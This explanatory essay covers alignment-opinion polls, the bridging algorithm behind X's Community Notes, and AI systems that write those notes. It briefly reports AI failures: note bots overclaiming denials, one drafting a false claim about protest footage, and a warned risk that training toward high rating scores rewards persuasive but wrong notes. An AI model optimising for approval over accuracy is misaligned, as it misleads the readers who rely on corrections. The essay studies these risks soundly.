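The surveys divide people differently partly because their questions covered different topics. Kupper's voters split over when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The Americans cared most about surveillance, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe another apparent conflict, between people concerned with AI's immediate harms and those more concerned with future risks from powerful systems. They argue that the perception of two opposing groups affects how people frame debates about AI. Surveys that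 report two camps could strengthen that perception, so it matters whether the camps exist.

CaML's polls let people answer on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain their answers, as several of Young's critics had asked. CaML didn't use the polls to look for camps. In the first round, in June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) invited readers of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* to point out ambiguous questions. The published report covers a second round, in which the EA Forum volunteers cast 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

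Among the volunteers, 89% wanted alignment to promote compassion, among other characteristics, and 84% thought deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their internal workings. The invited researchers were much less sure about deception, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. The largest gap concerned s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The researchers averaged 1.2 and the volunteers −1.2 on whether extra work on s-risks was more important than extra work on existential risk.

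The gap probably reflects whom CaML invited more than any disagreement between alignment researchers and amateurs. Howie Lempel, an EA Forum user, pointed out that about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more focused on suffering. CaML accepted the criticism and offered to make the panel's slant clear at the top of the report.

The finer scale didn't make the statements clearer. In the first round, the word "will" confused people, and Tidmarsh had to explain that full agreement meant certainty. In the second, CaML asked whether animal suffering would "not persist" after AGI. Some readers took this to mean that no animal would ever suffer again, but the organisers had meant an overwhelming reduction, in the way one might call hunger in France "solved". Vasco Grilo, another user, said his answers to such questions could range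 from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions.

The written explanations were more helpful. The volunteers were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who said it does tended to compare the attention the issue gets with how much is morally at stake, while those who said it doesn't tended to compare it with how much most people care. So the two groups could have agreed about how much work was being done.

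## Community Notes and Young's AI note writer

In 2025, Young's team built an AI program that writes Community Notes, the corrections that users of X, formerly Twitter, can add to posts. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young groups Community Notes with prediction markets, voting mechanisms and algorithms for clustering opinions as ways to improve thinking.

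### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. In *The Making of Community Notes*, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built it, recall that the pilot first accepted a note if 84% of raters found it helpful. Under such a rule, a side with enough raters can get its notes accepted on its own. The team tried several alternatives and chose a form of bridging.

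Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the algorithm that combines these ratings, and Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, summarise its core:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, and looks for the values on the right-hand side that best reproduce them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the viewpoints it finds still align closely with political ideology, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters and positive ones for right-leaning raters. The note's intercept is its helpfulness score, which measures how much raters like the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints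 would predict. X shows the note if the intercept meets a threshold, which has long been 0.40.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and every rater has a leniency of 0. Eighty raters have a viewpoint of +0.8 and twenty have a viewpoint of −0.8. Note A gets an average rating of 0.9 from the first group and 0.1 from the second, so:

0.2 + intercept + 0.8 × (note's viewpoint) = 0.9

0.2 + intercept − 0.8 × (note's viewpoint) = 0.1

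Adding the two equations gives Note A an intercept of 0.3, so it fails. Note B averages 0.7 in each group, so its viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.5. It passes, although its average across all hundred raters is lower than Note A's (0.70 against 0.74).

Polis would also score Note B higher, but it would calculate the score cluster by cluster. Community Notes instead uses each rater's ratings of many notes to place them on a continuous scale, so a note's score doesn't depend on how many groups there are or where the boundaries between them fall.

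The core model gives each rater only one viewpoint number, so it corrects for only one division. If the people who like and dislike Note A were spread evenly across left and right, both political groups would give it an average of 0.74. Its intercept would rise to 0.54 and it would pass, even though a fifth of raters still strongly objected. A dispute about AI that cut across party lines could look like this. A Polis poll on the subject would be more likely to reveal the split, because Polis computes its axes from the votes in that poll.

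The example also leaves out regularisation, a penalty that pulls intercepts towards zero. The penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, so it matters most when there are few, and a good note with few ratings gets a low score. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that, in practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it.

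### What Young built

Young's bot worked on posts that enough users had requested notes on. It first sent each post to Perplexity Sonar Pro, an AI model that searches the web and summarises what it finds with citations. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then drafted a note or decided that the post didn't need one. Because language models often invent links, the bot opened the page cited in the draft and had Claude check that its text supported the note.

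Each draft then went through three filters, which rejected it if the post was rhetorical or sarcastic, if the correction was minor, or if the note said that something hadn't happened instead of describing something that had. The remaining drafts went to X, where only people could rate them.

The filter against denials dealt with a persistent weakness in the bot, which Young found "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a little research. His instructions to the model used the example of rumours in 2025 that President Trump had died. They contrasted a bad note, which called the rumours false, with a good one, which said only that Reuters had reported Trump golfing on 29 August. The good note claims no more than its source supports. It also suits the algorithm because, according to Baxter and colleagues, people who disagree about most things can often still agree on notes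 about objective details, such as a video being two years old.

The bot wrote the first AI note that X showed to the public, and Young says a lead engineer at X credited it with this. Its notes received over 700,000 views in three weeks, but view counts don't measure how many people changed their minds or what share of the bot's notes raters accepted. Young called the note writer "mediocre" and said it had been producing "far too many mediocre/bad notes" before he added stronger filters. He didn't publish figures on how much the filters helped.

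The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and from the Future of Life Foundation. Much of the foundation's own funding came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Young doubted he would have done the work without Tallinn and the foundation. He expected to raise more money for an organisation that would improve the bot and bring the open-source Community Notes algorithm to other social media platforms. Meta, YouTube and TikTok were already testing or introducing similar systems. Young also promised a longer article about AI notes, but does not appear to have published it.

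### Who writes the notes now

AI's share of notes grew quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. By February 2026, the AI share was about 23%, according to Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) in *Briefing*. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

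It isn't clear whether any of those eight accounts was Young's. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute think tank using data up to March 2026, found that X had not disclosed who ran the AI accounts. The study cited Young's post as the only case of an author sharing details of his process.

X itself probably ran most of the eight. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, reported that in June their own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that earned Helpful status, which makes a note public. DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that by September, six accounts running this program were writing more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes. If Young's bot is still running, it can account for only a small part of the total.

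DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power that Community Notes was supposed to give its users. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other people's bots, with the same limits. A new bot must pass automated checks on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is roughly its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

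X's bots have an advantage over outsiders' bots even though both follow the same rules. X's bots drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which about 3,600 became Helpful. DiResta points out that an outsider would have to pay for the models and for access to posts on X, which X's engineers can use for free. Once deleted notes are included, about 9% of the X bots' notes become Helpful, about the same rate as other leading bots and a lower one than some of the most prolific human writers. X therefore seems to dominate because its bots write so many notes rather than because the notes are better.

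Human raters still decide which notes appear, but they can only choose from the notes that have been written. If one company writes most of them, its choice of posts and sources affects what readers see, even if every rater is independent.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. Daily Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and 42% of posts with Helpful notes in June had only AI notes. But if X's bots wrote 55% of the larger total, Helpful notes from other writers seem to have fallen by about 16% (0.45 × 1.86 ≈ 0.84). Human writers may have lost interest, or the bots may have reached the same posts first. The R Street Institute's earlier data don't show this fall. In those data, people submitted a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, but that figure counts all notes, not just Helpful ones.

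The distinction between human and AI notes is also becoming less clear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X has offered since February 2026. X's language model, Grok, drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

### Are AI notes better than human ones?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI notes become Helpful more often than human ones. The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes did, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own bot from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 13.1% of its notes became Helpful, compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts.

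The difference probably comes from which posts the notes were about. The R Street Institute compared all AI notes with all human notes, but bots choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed. People can write about any post, including those that few others will see. Li and Bakker avoided this problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their bot had to wait for enough users to flag a post. On posts with both kinds of note, the human one came first 66% of the time. Human notes therefore collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22), and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

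Individual ratings are a better guide to quality, and there the bot did well. This table gives the average share of ratings that called a note helpful:

| Raters | Li and Bakker's AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a slightly higher average helpfulness score than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18. In direct comparisons of an AI note and a human one, raters scored the two equally 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the remaining cases.

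The bots are worse at judging whether a post needs a note. In the R Street Institute's data, about half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, compared with 42% for human notes. Some bots had corrected jokes. Young's sarcasm filter was aimed at this problem, and he thought it should run before the bot did any research.

### Accuracy, speed and the limits of consensus

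The evidence that notes are accurate and useful mostly predates AI writers. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Baxter says people who disagree politically tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. This is plausible for claims that one side wants to be true and the other doesn't, but less so for mistakes that neither side has reason to notice.

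The rating system catches some errors. CJR found AI drafts that seemed not to account for Trump's second term, and raters kept them from appearing. But contributors can see drafts before approval. In October 2025, a bot drafted a note wrongly claiming that footage of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim, then deleted it.

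Community Notes is also slow. The R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict took a median of about six hours, whether a person or an AI had written them, and a tenth took about 45 hours or more. A misleading post can reach much of its audience in that time. AI can draft notes sooner, as Young hoped, but it doesn't make people rate them faster. According to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X tested a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 in response to complaints about slowness.

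According to DiResta, 88% of notes never get a verdict and remain marked "Needs More Ratings". Baxter and colleagues consider it healthy that many notes don't appear, because some are poor and a correct note that readers find unfair could reduce trust in the whole system. That is a good reason to reject notes that divide people, but it doesn't apply to notes that hardly anyone has seen. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes awaiting more ratings had fewer than ten, so for about half the backlog the immediate problem is a shortage of raters.

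When raters disagree, the rule can block accurate notes. DiResta, who studies election rumours and has built an AI note writer, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. People and bots proposed notes, but none passed. So the absence of a note is poor evidence that a post is true, especially on the most partisan subjects.

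An organised group can also try to exploit the rule. CJR describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had already become Helpful, but lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but CJR found at least twenty other similar requests from this channel or another. Bridging makes it difficult for one side to get a note rated Helpful on its own, but offers much less protection against one side blocking a note, because that side only has to withhold agreement.

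### The research agenda for AI-written notes

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. They wanted researchers to develop models trained to write notes, AI assistants for human writers and for raters, ways to reuse approved notes on similar posts, a scoring algorithm adapted to AI writing, and a system that any developer can join but that verifies that raters are real people.

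Their method would use the bridging algorithm to train the note-writing model. Another model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would respond to a draft and estimate the draft's intercept from those predictions. The note-writing model would then learn to produce drafts with high intercepts. Li and colleagues warn that this could reward notes that are persuasive but wrong. It could also make notes bland, discourage human writers and give raters more notes than they can handle.

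X has already moved in this direction. The Community Writer uses a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data. It samples up to three drafts from each of its writing models, and another model, trained on past ratings and outcomes, picks the best one. The Community Writer also deletes notes that are doing badly, which saves raters' time. These steps select for notes that people will rate as helpful. The 97% accuracy figure came from notes that nobody had optimised in this way, so it may not apply to the AI notes that X shows today. Researchers could find out by having experts check a fresh sample.

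Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI argue against a note and another defend it. A person would then judge the argument. The R Street Institute goes further, proposing that AI models submit ratings themselves, with less weight than human ones. Several models would represent different political perspectives. This could clear much of the backlog, but the models could predict agreement only from the past ratings they were trained on. They would be least reliable on new disputes, where nobody yet knows which people will agree.
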